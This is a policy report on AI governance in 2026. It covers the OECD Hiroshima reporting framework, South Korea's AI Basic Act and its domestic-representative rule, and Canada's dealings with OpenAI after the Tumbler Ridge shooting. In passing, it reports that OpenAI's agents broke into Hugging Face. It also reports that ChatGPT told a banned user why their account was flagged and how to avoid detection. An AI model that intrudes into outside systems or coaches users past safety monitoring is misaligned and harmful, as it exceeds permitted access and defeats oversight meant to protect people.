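The OECD launched the simpler version 2.0 in Paris on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. It planned to include reports filed by 1 September in its next analysis. Respondents now state whether they develop models, build applications or use other firms' systems, and each question is marked with the roles it applies to. Tick boxes, with space for explanation, have replaced much of the written response.

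Several of the new questions are closer to what the labs promised elsewhere. In the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, organisations must explain how they define the thresholds at which a severe risk becomes unreasonable, and a footnote mentions the Seoul commitments as one model. They must also describe who decides whether to release a model, on what evidence and with whose approval, and say whether any national AI safety institute takes part in their testing.

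Google might have answered that last question more fully in 2025, though only about the company in general and not about Gemini 2.5 Pro. An organisation without formal thresholds can answer the question on thresholds by describing its policies or decision-making instead.

Tick-boxes make the reports somewhat easier to compare, since a reader can count how many developers claim to do something, but they are less good at showing how well a company does it. One new question lists security measures for testing, including isolated test environments and limits on internet access. A company in OpenAI's position could have ticked both boxes the week before its agents broke into Hugging Face, because a ticked box doesn't show that the measure works.

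### Monitoring or learning

The G7 wanted a way to monitor whether companies apply the code, and the OECD still describes the reports as contributing to that. But the OECD states in its disclaimer that it does not review, screen or verify what organisations submit. Taking part "does not constitute compliance with, or equivalence to, other frameworks", so a company cannot use its report to show, for instance, that it has met its duties under European law. Organisations that report can receive recognition under a Hiroshima Process brand, but the OECD states that this does not certify compliance with the code of conduct either.

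Another defence of the exercise is that it was meant for learning. Companies see how others handle the same problems, and regulators and customers get a picture of the industry. Participants strongly objected to any ranking of the reports because it could punish honesty and discourage participation. University of Tokyo researchers who interviewed 11 of the organisations met the same resistance when they proposed a scoring system. The worry is reasonable, since a league table would discourage admissions like Anthropic's in 2024 that it had missed one of its own testing deadlines.

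But companies also need specific answers to learn from the reports. Competitors could have learned little from Anthropic's first report beyond where Anthropic keeps its documents. OpenAI's and Google's reports are more instructive, mainly for less experienced organisations. The labs can also learn from one another in other ways. Anthropic and Google both mention an agreement, made through the Frontier Model Forum, to share information about threats and vulnerabilities, which is probably more useful to them than a public questionnaire. The Korean school and the Romanian firm may have gained a good deal from taking part, but the G7 had been worried about other companies' models.

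The reports could be made more useful without ranking companies. Bogen and colleagues suggest a minimum set of details, answers written out in the form itself instead of links, and a note of which parts an independent auditor has checked. They also suggest that governments could favour companies with good reports when buying AI systems, which would give companies a reason to write them. It would also give companies more reason to exaggerate, so the auditing would have to come first.

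CAIDP, which belongs to a group of organisations supporting the Hiroshima Process, called the first reports a "meaningful step" in June 2025. In the same statement, it told G7 leaders that voluntary commitments would not give the legal clarity needed to protect people's rights, and asked them to turn the principles into enforceable law. In 2026 the OECD revised the questionnaire and kept it voluntary.

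## South Korea's AI Basic Act and foreign frontier developers

South Korea has gone further than the Hiroshima Process by making some reporting compulsory. Its AI Basic Act has applied to both foreign and Korean companies since 22 January 2026. A lab whose model meets three conditions must manage the model's risks and send the results to the science ministry. In January the government said that no model in the world met these conditions. A more modest rule has so far been more relevant to foreign labs. It requires large foreign companies to appoint a domestic representative, a person or firm in South Korea that deals with the ministry for them. By 7 August only Anthropic had done so, and the government has promised not to fine anyone before January 2027.

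### What the Act asks of a foreign lab

An enforcement decree that took effect with the Act supplies many of the numbers and procedures. Article 4 of the Act extends it to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. The lawyer Lee Su-kyung writes in *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?* (2026) that a company with no server or office in the country still falls under the Act if it offers a Korean-language service or earns money from Korean users. The US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* advises American firms to assess their compliance before launching a product there.

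The Act's duties cover transparency, "high-impact" uses and safety. The transparency rules require companies to tell users when a product runs on generative AI and to label what it produces. *22일 세계 첫 'AI 기본법' 전면 시행…'미완의 출발'*, in the Seoul daily Kyunghyang Shinmun, reports that these rules cover developers such as Google and OpenAI and businesses that build services on their models, but not people who only use the results. A realistic deepfake needs a visible mark, while an invisible watermark is enough for a cartoon.

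High-impact AI means systems that could seriously affect life, safety or basic rights in one of ten areas, including medicine, nuclear power, hiring and lending. Whether a system qualifies also depends on how serious the risk is and whether a person makes the decision. A ministry official said, for example, that hiring software does not count if it only recommends candidates and the personnel department chooses. The government expected few systems to qualify. A lab that supplies only the underlying model would seldom be the company using it to hire staff or approve loans, so these rules mostly concern its customers.

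The safety duties, in Article 32, are the ones written with frontier models in mind. Korean legislators added them because a highly advanced AI might escape human control. A company with a covered model must do the following:

- identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life;
- run a risk management system that monitors safety incidents and responds to them;
- submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT.

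The results go to the ministry, and according to lawyers and industry, the Act does not require the company to publish them. Article 32 does not set a level of danger at which the company must stop, whereas the labs promised in the Seoul commitments to set such levels themselves.

### The three conditions for the safety duties

The conditions are cumulative, so a model that fails any one of them is exempt. BSA, a trade association of software companies whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, sets them out in BSA's *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서* (2026), a submission to the ministry:

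1. The cumulative computation used to train the AI is at least 10^26 FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and the total is a measure of the size of a training run.
2. The company builds and operates the AI with the most advanced AI technology.
3. The AI risks having wide-ranging and serious effects on human life, physical safety and basic rights.

Many summaries give only the computation threshold. Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance*, for example, describes the duties as applying to any system above it. This is probably because the rules came out in stages. The Act left the amount of computation to the decree. According to Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*, the draft decree set that amount and left the remaining criteria for the minister to announce. Once the Act was in force, Digital Today, a Korean technology publication, also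 reported that a model must meet every requirement. BSA gives the threshold as "at least" 10^26 in one passage and "more than" 10^26 in another, a difference that would matter only for a model trained with exactly that amount.

Computation is the easiest of the three conditions to measure, but labs seldom publish the figure, so the ministry would usually have to ask for it. The second condition will exempt some models as they age, because a model that uses the most advanced technology when it is released might be ordinary two years later.

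The third condition is somewhat circular, because a lab has to assess a model's risks to find out whether the law requires it to assess them. Under Article 33, a company can ask the ministry to confirm whether a system is high-impact. Lee Su-kyung lists that request among the tasks of a domestic representative, but no equivalent request for the safety duties. A lab that thinks Article 32 does not cover its model may therefore stay silent, and the ministry might not learn its reasoning.

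The government said in January that no model in the world met the standard, but Kyunghyang Shinmun's report did not make clear whether this meant the computation threshold or all three conditions. If it meant computation alone, the statement is doubtful. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to meet California's frontier AI law, which also starts at 10^26 operations, and this suggests that OpenAI had trained such a model or expected to. The statement is easier to defend on the third condition, which leaves a good deal to judgement. It also predates Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra, the 2026 models that most alarmed governments.

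It is unclear whether the ministry has named a covered model since then, or whether any lab has filed results under Article 32. Until one of these happens, no one can check whether labs comply with the safety duties.

### The draft rules on how to comply

Article 32 leaves the practical details to a ministerial notice, which was still a draft on 24 August 2026, when BSA commented on it. Any lab that had filed results by then would have done so without final instructions.

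The draft's most demanding provisions cover safety incidents. A company would have to report an incident within 24 hours of learning of it, describe its first response within seven days of that initial report, and explain the outcome within 15 days of the initial report. The last report would have to cover the cause, the extent of the harm, what the company had done about remaining dangers, and how it would prevent a repeat. According to BSA, the EU's AI Act generally allows 15 days for a first report, with shorter limits for deaths and widespread harm. California also allows 15 days, but only 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

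BSA objected that nobody can be sure what counts as an incident. The draft defines one as a case in which an AI failure or similar event causes a risk to materialise or seriously harms public safety, and it defines risk in terms of life, physical safety and basic rights. South Korea's constitution lists many basic rights, including privacy, property and reputation. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody is known to have been hurt, but someone could argue that the intrusion infringed users' privacy or property. If the draft had covered OpenAI's models and the break-in had affected Korean users, OpenAI might have had a day to decide whether it counted as an incident.

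This criticism of the definition is fair. BSA's proposal to limit it to death, serious injury or major property damage would be clearer, but it would exclude the kind of near miss regulators most need to hear about. BSA's other requests, including a final report with no fixed deadline, would loosen the rules further.

BSA also wanted the ministry to shelve the notice until a working group had finished reviewing the Act. The ministry set up the group in March with academics, industry bodies and civil society organisations, and BSA takes part. BSA expects the group to consider whether computation is still the right measure and whether the duties should fall on models or on the products built from them. Companies have reason to dislike preparing for rules that may soon change, but BSA's account gives no end date for the review, and waiting for it would leave Article 32 without practical instructions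 until it ends.

### When a foreign company needs a domestic representative

Article 36 applies to AI companies that have no address or place of business in South Korea and meet at least one of several tests. Lee Su-kyung lists four from the decree:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won in the previous year;
- revenue of at least 10 billion won from AI services in the previous year;
- an average of at least one million users a day in South Korea during the last three months of the previous year;
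- a past fine under one provision of the Act, apparently the one on disobeying the ministry's orders.

The first test counts worldwide revenue, according to a Yonhap news agency report in Korea JoongAng Daily, *Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe AI usage* (2026). Accounts of the second test differ. Yonhap describes it as domestic sales, while Lee Su-kyung refers to revenue from AI services without limiting it to South Korea. In its submission on the draft decree, *「인공지능 발전과 신뢰 기반 조성 등에 관한 기본법」시행령(안)에 관한 의견서* (2025), BSA asked the ministry to base the revenue test on Korean users, which suggests that the draft did not already do so.

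Google far exceeds the revenue threshold of 1 trillion won, which Korea JoongAng Daily converts to 681 million US dollars. Its parent, Alphabet, had revenue of more than 350 billion dollars in 2025, over 500 times that amount. Google therefore needs a representative regardless of its number of Korean users or the other tests. In January, Yonhap named both Google and OpenAI as meeting the criteria.

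The second test, 10 billion won (about $6.8 million) in AI sales, matters more for a small company. If it counts sales worldwide, a foreign start-up with $7 million in AI sales and a few Korean customers would also need a representative.

Google's representative would need an address or office in South Korea, but not Korean nationality. Google would report the representative's name, address, telephone number and email to the ministry and publish them online. The representative would have three tasks: submitting the results of any safety work under Article 32, asking the ministry whether a system is high-impact, and helping with the duties on high-impact systems, which includes checking that the documents are accurate and current. If Google has no covered model or high-impact system, the representative would have almost nothing to do.

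If Google failed to appoint a domestic representative, the fine would be 20 million won (about 14,000 dollars), which Alphabet takes in as revenue in less than two seconds. The decree sets the same amount for every later offence, so the prospect of a second fine gives a company no more reason to comply than the first did.

### What the ministry can do to a company that refuses

*Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists three breaches that carry a fine of up to 30 million won: failing to tell users that a service runs on AI, failing to appoint a representative, and disobeying an order from the minister to stop or correct a violation. Neglecting the safety duties is not on the list. The ministry would first have to investigate under Article 40 and issue an order, and could fine the company only if it ignored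 that order, as Venture Square's *The Basic AI Act* explains for Korean start-ups.

Obeying an order to suspend a service in South Korea would cost a lab far more than the fine for disobeying it, which is at most 30 million won. A large company would probably comply anyway, because it has Korean customers, staff and other business with the government, and openly defying a ministry would bring bad publicity.

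The ministry is not yet using even these powers fully. The government promised companies a grace period of at least a year to adjust, so the earliest date for a fine is 22 January 2027.

### Which labs had appointed a representative

The latest available count is from 7 August 2026, more than six months after the duty began. ZDNet Korea reported that Anthropic was the only foreign company to have both appointed a representative and notified the ministry (Lee Na-yeon, 2026, *국내 대리인 신고 '앤트로픽'뿐…정부, 해외 AI 기업과 연내 회동*).

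| Company | Position on 7 August 2026 | Verdict on the representative rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Appointed a representative and notified the ministry | Kept |
| Google | Had applied; correcting its paperwork | Partly kept |
| OpenAI | Had not completed its notification | Not kept |
| Meta, xAI | Not among those that had finished; unclear whether the ministry considers them covered | Cannot be checked |

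The assessment of Anthropic is slightly generous, since it is unclear when in those six months the company filed. OpenAI may have acted since August. The ministry planned to meet the main foreign companies before the end of the year to hear why they were late and urge them to file, but it is unclear whether they have met.

People in the industry gave Lee Na-yeon two explanations for the delay. Foreign companies had been talking to the ministry about the Act since before it took effect, and had joined discussions on improving it, so they saw no urgency in a formality. Some were also thought to be waiting for the rules to change. In May the legislator Cho In-cheol and colleagues had introduced a bill that would require companies with a Korean subsidiary to appoint it as their representative, name a responsible member of staff and keep a permanent line of contact. If the bill passed, a company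 that appointed a law firm in June might have to appoint a different representative.

Both explanations are plausible, and neither reflects well on the rule. When a company is already in touch with the ministry, naming a contact does little for either of them. The ministry argues that regulators and users should be able to see officially whom to contact. That argument holds for users, who have no existing channel to the company.

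It is also unclear whether Article 36 applies to OpenAI and Google, because it covers companies without an address in South Korea and both have Korean subsidiaries. A ministry official told Lee Na-yeon that the test is who runs the service, so a company whose foreign headquarters runs it may need a representative even if it has a Korean subsidiary. This reading is sensible because the subsidiary is legally a separate company and may have no say over the model. But it rests on an official's remark, and the ministry has yet to settle such questions. One of its agencies commissioned a study of the criteria and procedures only shortly before August.

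South Korea's data protection law also has a rule on domestic representatives. Since October 2025, it has required foreign companies with a Korean subsidiary to appoint that subsidiary as their representative. Shortly before that change, the data protection regulator found that 16 companies with a Korean subsidiary, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had appointed a law firm or another company instead, and advised them to switch. They had met the older rule in the least demanding way available, and there is little reason to expect them to do more under the AI Basic Act.

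Changes to products are harder to trace to the Act. Google and OpenAI must label AI-generated material for Korean users, but both had already promised the White House in 2023 to develop ways of labelling it. A watermark on an image made in South Korea in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that the Act had any effect. Anthropic's appointment of a representative is almost certainly due to the Act, since a company would have no other reason to register a contact with the South Korean science ministry, but it does not change how Anthropic builds or tests its models.

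### Are Korean firms carrying more of the burden?

Korean companies complained before the Act took effect that it would bind them more tightly than their foreign rivals. Kwak So-young (2026) reported in the Seoul Shinmun article *쿠팡처럼 외국 빅테크만 빠져나갈라… AI기본법 역차별 우려* that the government had introduced domestic representatives largely to meet this complaint. Some observers expected the representatives to do little more than relay messages to headquarters and to have no responsibility of their own. An industry source also feared that other governments would retaliate by regulating Korean AI firms abroad.

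Lee Su-kyung disagrees about the contact point. If a representative breaks the law while carrying out its tasks, the Act treats the breach as the foreign company's own. This stops the company from shifting responsibility to its representative, but only once it has one, and in August two of the companies that plainly needed a representative had not finished appointing theirs.

So far the inequality between Korean and foreign firms is mostly potential. The grace period protects a Seoul start-up as much as OpenAI, and Korean firms don't need a representative. The difference will appear when the ministry starts to enforce the Act, because it can visit a company in Seoul but has to write to one in San Francisco. The same fine also does more harm to a small firm. Several of the complaints Kwak reports are about the size of the firm, since a large Korean company can pay for legal advice while a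 start-up might not survive being labelled a lawbreaker.

The draft notice on safety duties creates a less noticed problem. It would apply Article 32 to any company that modifies an AI so substantially that it meets the three conditions, and would count fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) towards the total computation. Suppose a foreign lab trains an open-weight model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the threshold. A Korean company downloads it and trains it further with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which takes the total to 1.1 × 10^26. If the model also meets the other two conditions, the Korean company would have to give the ministry an account of risks throughout the model's life, while the foreign lab would have no such duty. Yet the Korean company did less than a fifth of the training and cannot see how the lab did the rest.

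BSA made this argument without the numbers and proposed limiting such a company's duties to the risks created by its own changes. That seems right, although the problem would be rare, because fine-tuning normally takes a tiny fraction of the original computation and few Korean companies could afford the amount in the example. The draft also lets companies leave out computation that did not substantially improve the model, but it does not define "substantially".

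In response to the general complaint, the ministry says it has kept duties and penalties to the minimum necessary. It has opened a help desk for companies and says it will keep adjusting the rules based on their feedback. These measures address the start-ups' concerns better than the charge of unequal treatment. The ministry's main response to that charge is still the domestic representative requirement, along with a promise to keep talking to the foreign companies that have not appointed one.

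### A threshold that may catch nobody

Industry and civil society both dislike the threshold, for opposite reasons. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from a Washington think tank that usually favours light regulation, criticised the Act's "blunt regulatory triggers" on the grounds that they could misdirect oversight and hold back innovation. BSA expects the ministry's working group to reconsider the computation figure. A joint statement by Korean civil society groups called the Act biased towards industry and urged the government to accept the National Human Rights Commission's criticisms of the draft decree. Kim Ha-na, a lawyer who chairs a digital rights committee, told Kyunghyang Shinmun that the Act contains nothing on the rights of people affected by AI and should ban some uses.

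The government can defend a threshold that applies to no one at first. It described the safety duties as a precaution against future systems, and it chose 10^26 partly because the United States already used that figure, which spares foreign labs a second calculation. Companies also have no compliance costs until they build more powerful models. But the two extra conditions weaken this defence, because a lab that exceeds the American figure can still argue that it is exempt in South Korea.

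The Act also does not give the government access to the strongest foreign models, which is what it wanted most in 2026. On 23 October, when a legislator asked about Anthropic's Mythos, the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, replied, "We do not have access to Mythos now" (Lee Kyung-tae, 2026, *종일 프런티어AI 공방…배경훈 "국가적인 전략자산 차원, 반드시 확보"*). Even if the ministry decided that Mythos met all three conditions, Article 32 would entitle it to the results of Anthropic's risk management but not to the model. Bae said that Mythos had prompted the government in April to start planning its own frontier model, which another legislator estimated would cost about 5 trillion won in public money and 11 trillion in private investment.

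The National Assembly has begun to consider other ways to regulate such models. Ahn Se-jun (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August. One would make companies limit in advance what AI agents are allowed to do, which would address part of a gap the lawyer Kang Ji-won described at an event in Seoul on 16 November. She argued that the Act doesn't make clear who bears which duties, and has no adequate procedure for establishing responsibility when an AI acts on its own and causes harm (Kim Dong-won, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*).

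Another bill, from Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party and nine colleagues, would let the state designate models that pose a serious risk to national security or public safety. The ministry could then designate a model like Mythos without first proving how much computation went into it. The ministry would still need Anthropic's cooperation to learn anything about the model, and refusing would cost the company at most 30 million won unless the Assembly also raised the penalties.

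## Canada's voluntary code and OpenAI's changes after the Tumbler Ridge shooting

Canada has no AI law comparable to South Korea's, only a voluntary code from 2023 that none of the frontier labs signed. Its ministers therefore had no agreed commitments to hold OpenAI to in February 2026, when they learned that the company had banned the future Tumbler Ridge shooter from ChatGPT without telling the police. They summoned its executives to Ottawa and threatened legislation, and within ten days OpenAI had promised several changes. OpenAI says it had begun making the most important one, a lower threshold for contacting the police, months earlier. Outsiders have no good way to check whether it kept the other promises.

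### The code of 2023

The code has 18 measures, which Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada lists in a table. How many apply to a company depends on whether it develops a system or only runs one, and on whether the public can use the system. The developer of a public chatbot takes on 16 of them, including attacking its own system to find weaknesses, keeping a database of incidents and publishing a description of the training data. A company that only runs somebody else's system takes on at most six.

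The code is stricter than the Seoul commitments on outside scrutiny. Developers of publicly available systems agree to "multiple lines of defence, including conducting third-party audits prior to release", whereas companies can meet the Seoul commitments without involving any outsiders.

The Government of Canada's *Frequently asked questions for the Voluntary Code of Conduct* gives ChatGPT, Midjourney, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama as good examples of systems that should be subject to the code. None of the four companies behind them has signed it, and neither has Microsoft. Of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments, only Cohere and IBM have also signed the Canadian code. It is unclear why the other labs did not sign, since OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic had made similar promises to the White House two months before the code appeared.

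Nobody seems to have checked whether the 46 signatories do what they agreed to. The code sets no deadlines, requires no reporting and assigns no one to monitor it. In its 2024 briefing for the minister, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada called the growing number of signatures a "testament" to firms' commitment. Wang and colleagues, who audited the White House promises, mention the Canadian code among the voluntary measures of the period and warn that such measures often lack any monitoring mechanism. The right verdict on the signatories' compliance is "cannot be checked", although a patient researcher could check some measures, such as the published descriptions of training data.

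Parliament never passed the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, the bill that was to follow the code, and any successor has to start from the beginning, according to MLT Aikins' *The legal landscape of generative AI in Canada*.

The code would have made little difference in the Tumbler Ridge case even if OpenAI had signed it. Under the code, a company that runs a system agrees to monitor it for harmful uses and restrict its use where necessary, and OpenAI did both when it banned the account. None of the code's 18 measures concerns telling the police about a dangerous user.

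### The banned account

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT account for messages about violence, and employees reviewed it. OpenAI closed the account but did not report it to the police. Its vice president of global policy later wrote to the Canadian government that the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which was its test for going to the police (O'Leary, 2026).

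The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen OpenAI employees had debated the case and that some had urged the company to contact the police, according to Hindustan Times' *Canada summons OpenAI executives on Tumbler Ridge shooting suspect's ChatGPT use*. People now suing OpenAI allege that two employees who reviewed the account thought the threat was credible and recommended telling the Canadian authorities.

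The user then opened a second account. Mark Follman, a journalist at the American magazine Mother Jones, read large parts of both chat histories. He found that the chatbot had explained why OpenAI flagged the first account and had advised the user on how to avoid being flagged again, according to *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026).

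On 10 February 2026 the user, who was 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five pupils and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI told the police about her first account only after the attack. It found her second account after her name became public and reported that to the police too.

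### Ten days of pressure

The Wall Street Journal's report came out about ten days after the shooting. On 23 February Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said he had summoned OpenAI's senior safety staff, and they met him and the ministers of justice, public safety and culture in Ottawa the next day. Solomon said afterwards that the ministers were disappointed that the company had offered no "concrete changes". The justice minister, Sean Fraser, threatened new legislation unless OpenAI quickly changed its approach (BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*).

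O'Leary sent her letter on 26 February, two days after the meeting. Solomon replied publicly that he had "not yet seen a detailed plan" for carrying out its commitments. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called them "cold comfort for the people of Tumbler Ridge", though he gave OpenAI credit for coming forward after the attack, according to Global News' *AI minister wants more clarity on OpenAI's changes after Tumbler Ridge* (2026). On 4 March Solomon spoke by video to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and issued his own list of what Altman had agreed to.

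The letter and the minister's list overlap, but they differ on the two most demanding items.

| Promised change | Who announced it | Evidence by early December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep strengthening the criteria for police referrals, with Canadian officials and experts | OpenAI | OpenAI said in April that it had improved how it assesses and escalates threats | Cannot be checked |
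| Set up a direct contact point with the Canadian police | OpenAI and Solomon | No public confirmation known | Cannot be checked |
| Get better at detecting banned users who return | OpenAI | OpenAI said in April that it had done so | Cannot be checked |
| Review past flagged cases and report any missed ones to the police | Solomon only | No result known | Cannot be checked |
| Give the government a report on its new systems for finding high-risk users and repeat offenders | Solomon only | No published report known | Cannot be checked |

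The April statement, reported in Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*, is OpenAI's own account of systems that outsiders cannot inspect. OpenAI also promised to direct users in distress to helplines in their area, and it said in April that it was connecting people with local support. Anyone with a Canadian account could test that, but nobody seems to have published a test, so this report does not judge whether OpenAI has kept the promise.

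Ministers could easily have made several of these promises checkable. The police could confirm that a contact point exists. OpenAI could publish a yearly count of the cases it refers to Canadian police, and O'Leary had already committed the company to work on "transparency regarding our reporting to law enforcement". However, none of the promises had a deadline.

The two accounts differ most clearly on the review of past cases. Solomon said Altman had confirmed that OpenAI would apply its new standards retroactively and promptly report missed cases to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the federal police force (Global News, *OpenAI agrees to strengthen safeguards following B.C. mass shooting*, 2026). *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reported that the request covered every message flagged in the past year. O'Leary had not mentioned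 such a review in her letter. When a reporter asked about it, OpenAI's spokesperson described work on referral criteria and local context but did not specifically confirm the review (BetaKit, *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*). Altman may well have agreed to it on the call, but a minister's summary of a private conversation is weak evidence of a promise, as was Rishi Sunak's summary of what the labs had agreed to at Bletchley.

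Solomon's list also went further on the role of experts. O'Leary offered to work with Canadian experts on the referral criteria in general. According to Solomon, OpenAI would assess how to include Canadian specialists in privacy, mental health and policing in the review of individual high-risk cases. This committed OpenAI only to considering the idea, and outsiders could not tell whether it had done so.

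### What OpenAI had already changed

The change most likely to have mattered in this case came before the ministers got involved. O'Leary wrote that "several months ago" OpenAI had begun working with specialists in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement to refine its test for an imminent and credible risk. She said it had since made the criteria more flexible, to cover users who might be close to violence but had not discussed a target, a method and a time with the chatbot. Under the new criteria, she wrote, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 if it discovered that account today.

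She did not give an exact date for the looser criteria, but Global News understood that OpenAI had updated them several months before the letter, which would be before the shooting. If so, neither the shooting nor the Canadian government can have caused the update. Families of people who had died by suicide after talking to ChatGPT were already suing OpenAI in the United States, which gave it a possible reason to rethink how it handled users in crisis, but no public evidence connects those lawsuits to the new criteria.

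If OpenAI loosened its criteria in the autumn of 2025, a review of its banned accounts at that point might have led it to report the June account to the police before the attack. It had already banned that account for violent content, and according to O'Leary the account would have met the new criteria. However, OpenAI may have kept loosening the criteria until February, in which case the account might have met only the latest version. Nobody can know what the police would have done with a report. Still, a review of old cases was the only measure on either list aimed at accounts banned under the earlier criteria, and OpenAI has not publicly confirmed that it agreed to one.

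A looser test for referral does nothing about accounts that OpenAI has not noticed, such as the second one. O'Leary admitted that the company's system for finding returning offenders had missed it. Follman asked OpenAI whether its systems had ever flagged the account, and if so what it had done, but the company declined to answer any of his questions. In a November court filing, OpenAI argued that the warning signs were faint. Use of the account had fallen from an average of about 30 messages a day to about three from November 2025, and none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school (Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026)). That is a fair point about predicting the target, but it is less convincing on whether a user whom OpenAI had already banned for violence deserved a closer look.

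Government pressure can therefore explain fewer of OpenAI's actions. The contact point is the clearest case, because O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would set it up "per the request of the Ministers", and the company had little reason to invent that. The offer to adapt the criteria to Canada also seems to come from the meeting, as does the letter itself, which OpenAI produced within two days of leaving Ottawa without a plan. If the review of past cases and the report on new systems exist, they are almost certainly due to Solomon, since they appear only in his list.

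OpenAI was already under pressure when it met the ministers. The Wall Street Journal had embarrassed it around the world, and lawsuits over the deaths were foreseeable. The company would probably have announced something anyway, but the government got it to make specific commitments to Canada.

It also put this pressure on only one company. Solomon said in late February that he would meet other AI firms in the coming weeks to agree on a consistent approach to escalating such cases. Google, Meta and Anthropic are not known to have made comparable promises.

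### The Canadian institute's review

Solomon planned to have the Canadian AI Safety Institute examine OpenAI's systems and advise him. According to the Government of Canada's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, the institute's goal is to advance the science of AI safety so that governments can understand and act on the risks of advanced systems. Because the institute is a research body, it depended on OpenAI's cooperation.

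On 10 April Solomon told a Liberal party convention in Montreal that the institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was working on a report. "We will get accountability," he promised (CityNews' *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026)). On 30 April he withdrew part of that claim, telling reporters that the institute was still working out "exactly what they're going to get from OpenAI", including how to handle sensitive information about algorithms. He said the process was "probably a little beyond negotiating the info". In the same remarks, reported in Narcity's *Ottawa will wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge before regulating*, he said that ministers did not understand "what's in the black box of [OpenAI's] enforcement threshold" and that the government had to see the material before it could regulate.

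That is the last public news of the review. The institute had published no report by early December, and it is unclear whether OpenAI handed over everything the institute wanted. Solomon had asked the institute to advise his office, so it may have finished its work and reported privately. If so, the public has not received the accountability he promised in Montreal.

Ministers still seemed poorly informed in September, seven months after Solomon had summoned OpenAI. When Mother Jones published extracts from the chats, the central evidence, he said they raised serious questions about how the company had responded to warning signs, and his statement made clear that he had not previously known what they contained, according to ABC Color's *Canadá cuestiona a OpenAI sobre chats de autora de la matanza* (2026). The institute had asked about protocols rather than chats, and OpenAI could cite the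 police investigation as a reason for not sharing the chats. But it is hard to judge whether a threshold is sensible without seeing the messages that fell below it.

### A bill that discloses thresholds without setting one

The government partly carried out its threat to legislate. At the end of April it had not decided whether its planned online harms bill, which followed two failed attempts at such a law, would cover chatbots, but the bill it introduced on 10 June did. The Tumbler Ridge shooting was probably the deciding factor. Marc Miller, the culture minister, cited it when he presented the bill. *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026), a memo dated the day OpenAI's staff came to Ottawa, had urged him and Solomon to include chatbots.

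Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, would require certain chatbot services to reduce the risk of harmful content and behaviour. They would also have to disclose how serious a crisis, such as a user planning to hurt somebody, must be before they report it (Canadian Heritage's *Government of Canada introduces legislation* (2026)). A new Digital Safety Commission would enforce the rules.

The duty on thresholds addresses Solomon's complaint about the black box, since companies would have to disclose their thresholds, but it does not require them to report anyone. OpenAI could have complied in June 2025 by publishing the test that led it not to call the police. Eby had wanted a national threshold at which every AI company must report planned violence, with consequences for those that fail to. His government's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the bill fell short of what the province wanted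 but could not come soon enough.

There are good reasons to hesitate over a mandatory threshold for reporting chats to the police. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, warned that lower, compulsory reporting standards could harm privacy, and compared them to asking Google to monitor people's emails and report on them. The technology commentator Amber Mac rejected the comparison because chatbots, unlike email, are designed to be agreeable and persuasive. That difference is a good reason to regulate chatbots' replies, but it has less bearing on when a company should report what a user wrote, so Geist's concern still applies to reporting. A low threshold would lead companies to report many people who use a chatbot to vent or write fiction.

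None of this will affect a lab soon, because officials expected that the bill could take a year to pass and that the commission would take another 18 months to set up, according to CNA's *Canada's move to rein in AI chatbots*. On that schedule, the commission would start work around the end of 2028. When a reporter asked Solomon on 23 September about Canadian leadership on AI safety, he pointed to the chatbot rules, which were still a proposal (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety*).

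### The lawsuits in California

Victims' families and survivors sued OpenAI and Altman in California, and British Columbia joined them in September, alleging that the company was negligent in not alerting the police. By late November there were 41 suits. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss them all. Its lawyers argued that the US constitution protects conversations with a chatbot as free speech, that ChatGPT is a service and not a product, and that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist with a legal duty to protect third parties. Altman had apologised in a public letter in April for OpenAI not telling the authorities.

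A ruling that AI companies have a duty to warn would give every one of them a financial reason to report dangerous users. It would in effect set the reporting threshold that Bill C-34 leaves to the companies.

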